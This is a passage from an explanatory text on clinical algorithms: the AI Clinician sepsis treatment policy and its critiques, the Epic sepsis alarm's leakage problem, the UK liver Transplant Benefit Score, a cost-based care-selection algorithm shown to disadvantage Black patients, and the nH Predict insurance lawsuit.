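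The developers replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the score for never treating depends only on the healthiest patients. But they denied that the same bias explains their own policy's score, since that policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This reasonably answers the narrow charge that the program had learned to do nothing. However, a policy that gives more drugs can still get its score from a small, unusual group of patients, and the 25 in Gottesman's test were clearly unusual.

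A second piece of evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients died least often when their doses were close to its recommendations. A graph of the death rate against the difference between the given and recommended doses was U-shaped, with its lowest point where the difference was near zero. Gottesman and colleagues found similar U shapes for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the dose ranges a policy can recommend are close to zero on the graph's scale. Large differences therefore occur mostly in patients who received large doses because they were very ill.

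The recommendations also depend on how the software groups patients. Gottesman and colleagues repeated the grouping from different random starting points, using 100 groups, and the resulting policies chose the same treatment only 26% of the time. The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions with different groupings and kept the one with the best score after allowing for statistical uncertainty. This is a sensible way to choose a version, but it doesn't justify letting a patient's dose depend on a random starting point.

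No amount of extra data removes the problem of unmeasured severity. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that severely ill patients may receive fluids earlier and still do worse, so early fluids can look harmful. The same confounding by treatment made asthma look protective in the pneumonia records, but here it can enter at every step. In their earlier experiments, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the policies recommended options that doctors had hardly ever tried. A doctor would know that a lack of recorded deaths under a rarely tried treatment is not evidence that it works.

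### Survival as the only reward

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the AI Clinician's reward. Fluids and vasopressors act on blood pressure within minutes or hours, but the program is not rewarded for maintaining blood pressure, so it may never learn to use the drugs for that purpose. They rebuilt the program using data from 5,366 patients and one-hour time steps. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient while the patient's blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours.

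Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model, trained on a much narrower group of patients, and that one hand-picked case proves little. They also asked why the patient's real doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests that the records were missing something about her. On the choice of reward, they argued that survival is what matters to patients, and that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes made long-term survival worse.

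Rewarding a program for blood pressure and rewarding it for survival can both go wrong. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a program rewarded only for reaching a target blood pressure might do long-term harm with excessive vasopressor. If survival is the only reward, the program gets the same 100 points whether a patient recovers fully or lives with permanent organ damage. Survival is also a weak signal of whether any single dose was right, because that one result follows as many as 20 decisions. A mixed reward would help, but someone has to decide how many points to deduct for an hour of low blood pressure compared with a death.

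Limiting the treatments a program can choose can also distort the policy it learns. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation much more often than doctors did. It could identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options.

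The four-hour steps cause another problem. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one step, the record may show a normal average pressure together with a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues feared that the program would learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it a first compromise with the available data.

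Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, found a case much like this after rebuilding the AI Clinician from its published code. They looked for patient states in which the policy recommended far more treatment than doctors usually gave. One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors were gently removing fluid. For patients in the same state, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid, just enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial dose of vasopressor, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs.

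Doctors had chosen the policy's action in six of the 632 examples of this state in the records. Komorowski and colleagues had defended the program by saying that it doesn't suggest actions doctors almost never take. By their count, more than 5% of patients had received the policy's action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had received it, so there was less evidence for it.

Ji and colleagues also followed this patient through the simulated intensive care unit. In most runs she left while still on vasopressors, twice within four hours of receiving the drug. Doctors would reduce the dose and watch her before letting her leave. Another patient, who had advanced lung cancer, died in reality but survived in all five simulated runs. The program's measurements didn't include her cancer, and the published code left out the score for other illnesses that the 2018 paper had listed.

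The bypass case comes close to a purely non-human error, because nearly all the numbers were normal and should have reassured even a clinician who saw nothing else. Ji and colleagues looked for extreme cases, so they don't show how often the policy makes such errors. But a reader with the medical notes could spot the errors quickly, even though they weren't visible in the policy's average score.

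### Counting dangerous recommendations

Some of the AI Clinician's developers later tried to measure its safety more directly. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with expert clinicians to define four hazards in advance, then counted how often doctors and the program chose each one. They drew 984,269 decision points from the Boston records.

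| Hazard | Times it could occur | Times doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure, maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and probably too little fluid, no fluid given | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure and probably too much fluid, maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

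The original AI Clinician chose three of the hazards significantly less often than the doctors did, and the difference for the third hazard in the table was not significant. Overall, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices and the program made 20,079. The researchers then retrained the program, deducting 30 points from its reward for each hazardous choice. The new version made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12% fewer than the doctors.

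This is a better kind of evidence than the policy's overall score, because a doctor can judge each hazard without knowing how the program works. It also shows how to repair a badly specified reward. Still, the improvement is modest, and the researchers measured it on the same records they used for training. The penalties covered only these four hazards, and Festor and colleagues name others that a finished system would need to avoid, such as giving large amounts of fluid to people with heart failure.

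The comparison with doctors is also less favourable to the program than the totals suggest. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, often in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Other untreated patients may have been dying and had their treatment stopped, although the researchers tried to exclude them. After some brain haemorrhages, doctors raise blood pressure on purpose. So some of the 21,489 choices were probably correct, and made for reasons the program cannot take into account.

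Festor and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly, since the new policy scored 90, against 99.5 for the old one and 0 for the doctors. These scores are hard to believe because, on a scale from −100 to +100, they would mean that almost nobody dies under the old policy and half of all patients die under their doctors' care. The 90-day death rate in the original study was 18.9%.

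Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device that recommends doses directly to patients. Imperial College London's earlier *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* was less restrained. In it, the senior author Anthony Gordon said the system could learn the best option for each patient at a given moment. Researchers have since used the AI Clinician's suggestions in experiments on doctors, including one with 24 patient scenarios in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*.

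### Newer treatment policies

Some later work applies reinforcement learning to a narrower decision. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used it only to decide when patients already on one vasopressor, norepinephrine, should start a second, vasopressin. The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital. Because the rule covers one decision instead of 25 options every four hours, many more patients match it, which makes the estimate more reliable. Unmeasured differences in severity could still bias the estimate, and only a randomised trial could show that starting vasopressin earlier caused the lower death rate.

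*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with intensive care doctors, estimated the value of its program's advice from past records and also used expert ratings of possible dose combinations. Ratings don't depend on finding past patients who happened to receive the same treatment, but they make current expert opinion the standard. They can therefore expose a dangerous dose but can't show that a program has found a better treatment than the experts know.

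Trials on patients are still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, describes most of the evidence on AI and fluid treatment as retrospective.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis alarms reached patients much sooner than learned doses, partly because an alarm only prompts a clinician to check the patient. The best-known alarm came from Epic, which supplies electronic record systems to many American hospitals. Its Sepsis Model calculated a risk score every 15 minutes from the patient's record. Epic had developed it using data from about 405,000 patient visits in three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hospitals could switch it on without any published independent test of its accuracy.

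Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) supplied one in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
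| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. This is probably the most useful number in the study, because an alarm is meant to help these patients. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital first, but a different alert threshold could not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

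Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Wong's may come from clinicians' own orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and those orders go into the record. A model that uses them can raise a patient's risk score because a doctor already suspects sepsis. Data scientists call this leakage, because information about the answer reaches the model through its inputs.

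Suppose that 100 patients in 1,000 have sepsis. Doctors have ordered blood cultures for 80 of them, and for 90 of the other 900. An alarm that goes off after every order has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.85, but it only flags patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. It misses all 20 septic patients without an order, who are the ones an alarm could help.

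Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the Epic model for this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they used scores from the whole hospital stay, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when they also removed scores from after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, so the model's apparent accuracy came largely from clinicians' existing suspicions.

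This resembles the skin classifier that associated a surgeon's ink with melanoma, but the effect is harder to see because a blood culture order is a sensible clue. A visiting doctor who saw the order would also suspect sepsis, but she would not report that suspicion to the colleague who placed the order as if it were new information.

Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address the right faults, but even removing antibiotic orders may not be enough, because other inputs can also reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. For example, a nurse who is worried about a patient measures the patient's blood pressure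 more often, and a model can learn from the number of measurements.

Another alarm, TREWS, has stronger evidence from use on real patients. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022), Adams, Henry and colleagues followed its use at five American hospitals. After adjustment, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours. However, the hospitals didn't randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians might respond sooner to patients with clearer symptoms, or on shifts when they have more time to give good care, so the alarm may explain only part of the difference.

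### What a silent trial can settle

Hospitals can test a sepsis alarm in a silent trial by recording its output without showing it to staff, as the British sites did with chest X-ray triage. Researchers note the time of each alarm and of the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics, and experts later review the records to decide who had sepsis. The researchers can then count the septic patients for whom the alarm came first and calculate how many hours earlier it came. They can also count false alarms per ward per day and choose a threshold that keeps them to a number staff could cope with.

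A silent trial also tests the program on the data that a hospital has at the time. In the AI Clinician's records, laboratory results were timed from when staff took the sample, so the program sometimes used results that the doctors had not yet received. On a live feed, it would have only the results that the laboratory had already reported. The trial would also reveal missing measurements and broken connections without putting patients at risk.

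Clinicians don't see the alarms in a silent trial, so it can't show whether they would respond to them or whether patients would benefit. It can show even less about a program that chooses doses. Researchers could count how often its doses differ from the doctors', and clinicians could review the largest differences on the same day, while they still remember why they chose otherwise. Such a review would probably have caught the recommendation for the heart patient. But her doctors would still have chosen her doses themselves, so nobody would learn how she would have done on the program's doses.

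Testing whether the program's doses reduce deaths requires a randomised trial in which patients receive those doses and a doctor can overrule the program. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%, the trial would need about 12,000 patients.

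## Formulas that decide who gets a liver or extra care

The AI Clinician's developers rewarded it only for patient survival, but it was never used to treat anyone. Since March 2018, Britain has offered many donor livers to real patients ranked by a formula that predicts survival. American hospitals have used a different formula to choose which patients get extra help with chronic illness. Most of the problems with both formulas came from what their designers chose to predict.

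### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

Before 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, usually offered a liver to the transplant centre that covered the donor's area. The centre then chose among its own patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The National Liver Offering Scheme now offers livers from donors who died of a brain injury to named patients at any of the seven centres. If a donor died because the heart stopped, the liver still goes to a centre, where doctors choose the patient, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026).

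The scheme's designers considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust explains to patients. A liver could go to the person most likely to die without it (need), the person likely to live longest with it (utility), or the person whose life it would extend the most (benefit). These goals often lead to different choices, because the sickest patient may not live long even with a new liver, while the patient with the best prospects may be able to wait. Britain adopted the benefit approach, which reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life in a simulation described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*.

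The Transplant Benefit Score measures benefit with two statistical models that researchers fitted to British transplant records. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long she would survive after a transplant. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so the same patient gets a different score for each liver. If $S_0(t)$ is her chance of being alive at time $t$ without a transplant and $S_1(t)$ her chance with one, the score is in essence

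$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^{5\ \text{years}} \big[S_1(t) - S_0(t)\big]\,dt,$$

which is the average number of extra days that the models expect her to live over the next five years if she gets this liver.

A doctor can turn down a liver offered to her patient. She often has to decide at night, and some centres accept offers more readily than others. But she can't move another of her patients up the ranking. For patients further down, the score takes effect without a clinician's approval, so the scheme is autonomous for them.

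### What a five-year limit does

Suppose a liver would suit two patients, and the models know exactly how long each of them will live. The numbers are invented.

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Total gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 35 | 32 | 2 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain almost three times as many years. Both would live past the limit after a transplant, so their scores differ only because of how soon each would die without one, and the younger patient's score can rise only if she gets sicker.

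A long enough limit would reverse the order. With a limit of $T$ years, where $T$ is between 12 and 35, the younger patient gains $T - 3$ years and the older one gains 11, so the younger patient comes first when $T$ is more than 14. Even perfect predictions wouldn't determine whether $T$ should be 5 or 20.

One reasonable argument for a short limit is that giving this liver to the older patient might save both, because the younger patient can wait three years for another liver and the older patient only one year. That works only if the younger patient reaches the top of the list in time, and she may not if other older patients keep joining ahead of her. But the designers chose a short limit because they lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient charities.

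By contrast, a 2008 American proposal for allocating kidneys would have put younger recipients first across the board, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The plan aimed to maximise the years of life gained from transplants. Its effect on age probably differed because it counted years much further into the future.

### Younger patients and patients with cancer

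In August 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer for a liver than patients over 60. A longer wait isn't necessarily unfair, because younger patients might be less ill. A modelling study from Edinburgh, which PSC Support and the other charities quote, used the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit to compare scores for patients whose disease was equally severe. The figures below are medians, and UKELD is a British measure of liver disease severity.

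| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The formula counts at most five years (about 1,826 days) of survival after a transplant, and both groups come close to that limit. Almost all of the difference in their scores therefore comes from how long they are predicted to live without a transplant. As a result, some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

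Part of this difference may be real, because older people may well cope worse with a failing liver. But confounding by treatment, which made asthma look protective in pneumonia, could also exaggerate the difference. If centres used to transplant the sickest young patients quickly, the young patients who stayed on the list would have been healthier than those who left it, and a model fitted to waiting-list records would underestimate the danger to young patients.

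Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. This is probably too strong for transplants as a whole, because transplant centres allocate some livers themselves and can still give one to a young patient. Livers allocated this way made up about a quarter of British liver transplants in the matching scheme's first seven and a half years.

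The score also put patients with liver cancer at a disadvantage. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added a tumour to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and recalculated their scores. The tumour made an offer less likely because the formula predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

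No liver doctor would think that a tumour improves a patient's chances. The old records suggest a possible cause of the formula's error. Patients who join the list because of cancer often have livers that still work fairly well, and many would have had a transplant before the tumour could kill them. The formula may therefore have learned from records that included few deaths from cancer.

### Deaths on the waiting list

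NHS Blood and Transplant replied, in agediscrimination.info's paraphrase, that it makes tough choices to save as many lives as possible. The early results support this. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, with no loss of survival after transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, covers a longer period, and its results are less clear-cut. It counts adults who died on the list or left it because their condition had worsened, and gives the range across yearly groups.

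| Died or became too ill | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years of joining | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The scheme's best years were clearly better than the years before it, but its worst were no better. It's also hard to tell how much the formula contributed, because the pandemic interrupted the scheme for more than three months in 2020 and surgeons have since become able to use more livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Survival one year after a transplant didn't change significantly.

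Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups after 2018. Older patients had been more likely to die waiting, and the scheme moved livers towards them. This makes the complaint about age harder to judge, because the scheme improved fairness if that means an equal chance of surviving the wait, but worsened it, at least by the Edinburgh figures, if it means equal priority for equally severe disease. The charities accept that fewer people now die waiting, and that nobody designed the scheme to equalise waiting times. Their main objection is that the score doesn't account for patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient described an itch so constant that she could hardly sleep, and another, who had a transplant at 27, had planned how to end her life if it got any worse.

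### Changes to the score

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme – Updating the Estimates* (2021) shows how technical some of the important choices were. When statisticians refitted the models to newer patients, they got unexpected results and began to examine the models' baseline year of registration. The organisation's liver advisory group agreed to change the baseline from the earliest year to the latest group of years, 2013 to 2016. The choice of baseline can change the scores, though few patients would recognise it as a decision about who gets a liver.

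The updated estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023, after a monitoring committee discussed the matter, the organisation also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, even though that factor had been statistically significant. The charities say one adjustment was meant to help patients with liver cancer, and in April 2025 they were still asking whether it had worked.

In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change into the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared in the rankings. Staff removed it eight days later. A mistake by one centre would have affected only that centre's patients.

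A review committee has since recommended a larger redesign. PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* describes a September 2025 draft that recommended ranking patients by need instead of benefit. (PSC, primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a bile duct disease that often develops in people in their thirties or forties.) The measure of need would go beyond the risk of death and could include quality of life. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted factor, patients with certain diagnoses would get extra points, and patients could appeal against their priority.

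Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter about cancer, would lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described the Transplant Benefit Score. The redesign may take a while, since PSC Support complains that some changes agreed earlier had not been made after more than five years.

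### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients who will need the most care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. According to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, this algorithm influences the care of over 70 million people.

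The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra-help programme, and asked doctors to consider many patients with lower scores. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' medical records. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

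The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, but Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same illnesses. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* explains that Black patients are less likely to seek or receive care. Suppose that each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's, and that the program admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000. A white patient would qualify with four conditions, but a Black patient would need five. Testing how accurately the program predicts costs would not reveal this problem, because every prediction is correct.

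This is a non-human error in the sense that a doctor who saw a patient with five serious illnesses wouldn't call her healthy just because her bills were low. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors corrected only a small part of the bias when they decided whom to enrol.

The researchers ran a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off for automatic selection. They estimated that this would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* wrongly attributes this increase to replacing the target. Changing the target had a smaller effect. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the target was cost, and 26.7% if it was the number of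 active chronic conditions. They then worked with the program's manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

The number of conditions a patient has isn't a neutral target either. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so her count will be too low for the same reason that her costs are. Someone also has to decide whether mild asthma should count as much as heart failure. Insurers face a similar choice when they use a patient's predicted length of stay to decide when to end cover.

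The study covered one program at one hospital, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the results may not apply elsewhere. But any program that predicts cost can make this mistake if some patients have less access to care. The bias checklist now includes a question for developers about whether their target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) describes medical societies that are removing race from clinical formulas. Removing race may correct other errors, but it would not have prevented this one, because the program did not use race. It is unclear how many care programs still select patients by predicted cost.

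### Rules and exceptions

A committee that allocated livers case by case would also make value judgements, but it could make an exception for the woman whose itch kept her awake. The Transplant Benefit Score doesn't include itching, so her itch can't raise her priority. A national panel can admit an unusual patient to the waiting list, but its approval doesn't raise that patient's priority.

People have written some exceptions for whole groups of patients into the scheme. One covers patients whose disease fits neither of the score's main categories, chronic liver disease and liver cancer. They are ranked by waiting time, and a random draw sends them about 10% of the livers at this stage. Another covers critically ill patients whose already diseased liver has suddenly failed. The Royal Free Hospital says that doctors used to consider many of them too sick for a transplant, and that 70% died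 within 28 days. They now get priority. Such exceptions are fairer than favours to individuals, but they help only patients whose problem the committee has already noticed.

Centres also make up for the formula by allocating some livers at their own discretion. PSC Support calls these livers a "lifeline" for some of its patients, because doctors can give them to people whose scores leave them waiting. It wants centres to keep this freedom until a revised scheme has been shown to be fair.

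This is a good argument for keeping some discretion, but not for going back to the old system. Before 2018, a patient's chances depended partly on where she lived and who else was waiting at her centre. Even in good faith, doctors at different centres could weigh the same facts differently, and a doctor could favour a patient she knew well without anyone being able to show it. The old system used formulas too, since centres estimated need with a statistical score.

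A formula makes such differences in treatment much easier to find. Attia and colleagues could add a tumour to a simulated patient and leave everything else the same, which nobody can do with a committee's past decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare tens of thousands of patients by a single score. But these checks require access to the formula or its results, and the charities complain that even the weights in the Transplant Benefit Score aren't clear to patients. The 2025 review recommended a tool for calculating a patient's priority. PSC Support considers such a tool necessary for any appeals process, since patients can hardly challenge a score they can't see or understand.

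## Algorithms that end or deny insurance cover for care

Health insurers mostly decide whether to pay for care that is available, whereas donor livers are so scarce that any way of allocating them leaves someone waiting. In the United States, some insurers use machine-learning systems to predict how much care a patient will need, while others use software that only checks claims against fixed rules. Patients have sued over both kinds of system.

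### How a prediction becomes a limit

Suppose five patients of the same age and with the same injury need 10, 14, 18, 25 and 43 days in a nursing home. The average is 22 days, so 22 is a sensible prediction for the next patient like them. But if the insurer treats that average as a limit for each patient and stops paying on day 22, two of the five lose their cover too early, one by three days and the other by 21.

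A physiotherapist would probably not make this mistake about a patient in front of her, because she can see whether he can get out of bed.

Such a limit can also distort the records. If patients go home when their cover ends, the five stays become 10, 14, 18, 22 and 22 days, which average about 17, and a model refitted to these records would predict 17 days. If the insurer then stopped paying on day 17, the next set of records would average 15, although the patients need as much care as before. The example is invented, but any model that learns from past stays could underestimate how long patients need care if insurers cut some of those stays short.

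### What nH Predict does

The best-documented dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a company that manages care for insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. The patients who are suing had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the government pays to provide the benefits of Medicare, its insurance programme for older and disabled people.

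UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the program as a planning tool for patients who have left hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. The tool estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much her physical abilities will improve there, how much therapy she will get and what help she will need afterwards. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

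The lead case is that of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. By the plaintiffs' account, he did no physical activity for a month while the bones healed, and started physical therapy in July. UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying more days were "not medically necessary". His therapist was still noting weakness and reduced movement. His family appealed unsuccessfully and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

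The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. Citing reporting by STAT, they say that managers set a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions. If the target applied to each patient, it would have left almost no room for individual needs, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to the average over many patients, an employee could have extended one patient's stay, but would have been under pressure to shorten another's.

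UnitedHealth Group denies this. It says naviHealth's care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not refuse it. Coordinators who can't tell whether care is necessary refer the case to a doctor, and only these doctors deny cover. According to the company, the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. When the company filed this account in February 2026, naviHealth had about 2,000 coordinators and 122 such doctors. A spokesman said in 2023 that the tool was a guide and "not used to make coverage determinations", as the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports.

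The company describes nH Predict as decision support, but also says that coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient's stay is still necessary. This could affect who loses cover even if a doctor makes every denial. Suppose a patient needs six weeks of care, and each review before then has a 10% chance of wrongly ending her cover. Her chance of losing cover too early is 19% with a review every two weeks and 41% with a review every week. A program that predicts a short stay could therefore cause more wrong denials just by prompting earlier and more frequent reviews. The size of this effect depends on how coordinators use the predictions, which the two sides dispute.

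### What the court has decided

No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone's care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let the patients sue for breach of contract and of the contractual duty of good faith. DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) adds that he didn't require them to finish Medicare's appeals process before suing.

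The remaining claims depend on a sentence in the insurance documents promising that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will ask whether the insurer kept that promise, not whether Lokken needed more therapy or whether the predictions were accurate.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators. The company does not have to hand over the program's source code, rules or data. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how employees used the predictions, but they can't run the program on test patients the way researchers ran the British liver score.

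The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the software, because the insurer also handed the reviews to a new company with its own employees and procedures. A higher denial rate could also include more correct denials as well as more wrong ones.

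The patients want to represent everyone affected by the alleged practice, but the court hasn't yet allowed a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for one, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients argue that members overpaid for their plans because they didn't get the human review they were paying for. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the central allegations and invokes the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

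### Why successful appeals don't give an error rate

News reports often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint, in which the plaintiffs say they believe over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Even if that is correct, it describes only the denials that patients appealed.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 10 of them, and reviewers reverse 9. If the reviewers are always right, 9 of the denials were wrong and 1 was correct, but nobody has checked the other 990. If all of those were correct, the share of wrong denials is 9 in 1,000, or 0.9%. If all of them were wrong, it is 999 in 1,000, or 99.9%. In general, with $N$ denials, $a$ appeals and $r$ reversals,

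$$\frac{r}{N} \;\leq\; \text{share of wrong denials} \;\leq\; \frac{r + (N - a)}{N}.$$

This range narrows as patients appeal more denials. The complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that number comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage plans. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article critical of insurers, gives figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. At a success rate of 80%, between 9.6% and 97.6% of all the denials were wrong. Even the lower number is troubling, because it means that insurers wrongly refused about 300,000 requests that year.

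The true share could lie almost anywhere in the range, because the patients who appeal are not a random sample. Those with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate could overstate how many of the other denials were wrong. But someone who is confused after a stroke and has no family nearby may not appeal even a plainly wrong denial. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer judged badly, because a doctor may have sent in missing paperwork after the denial.

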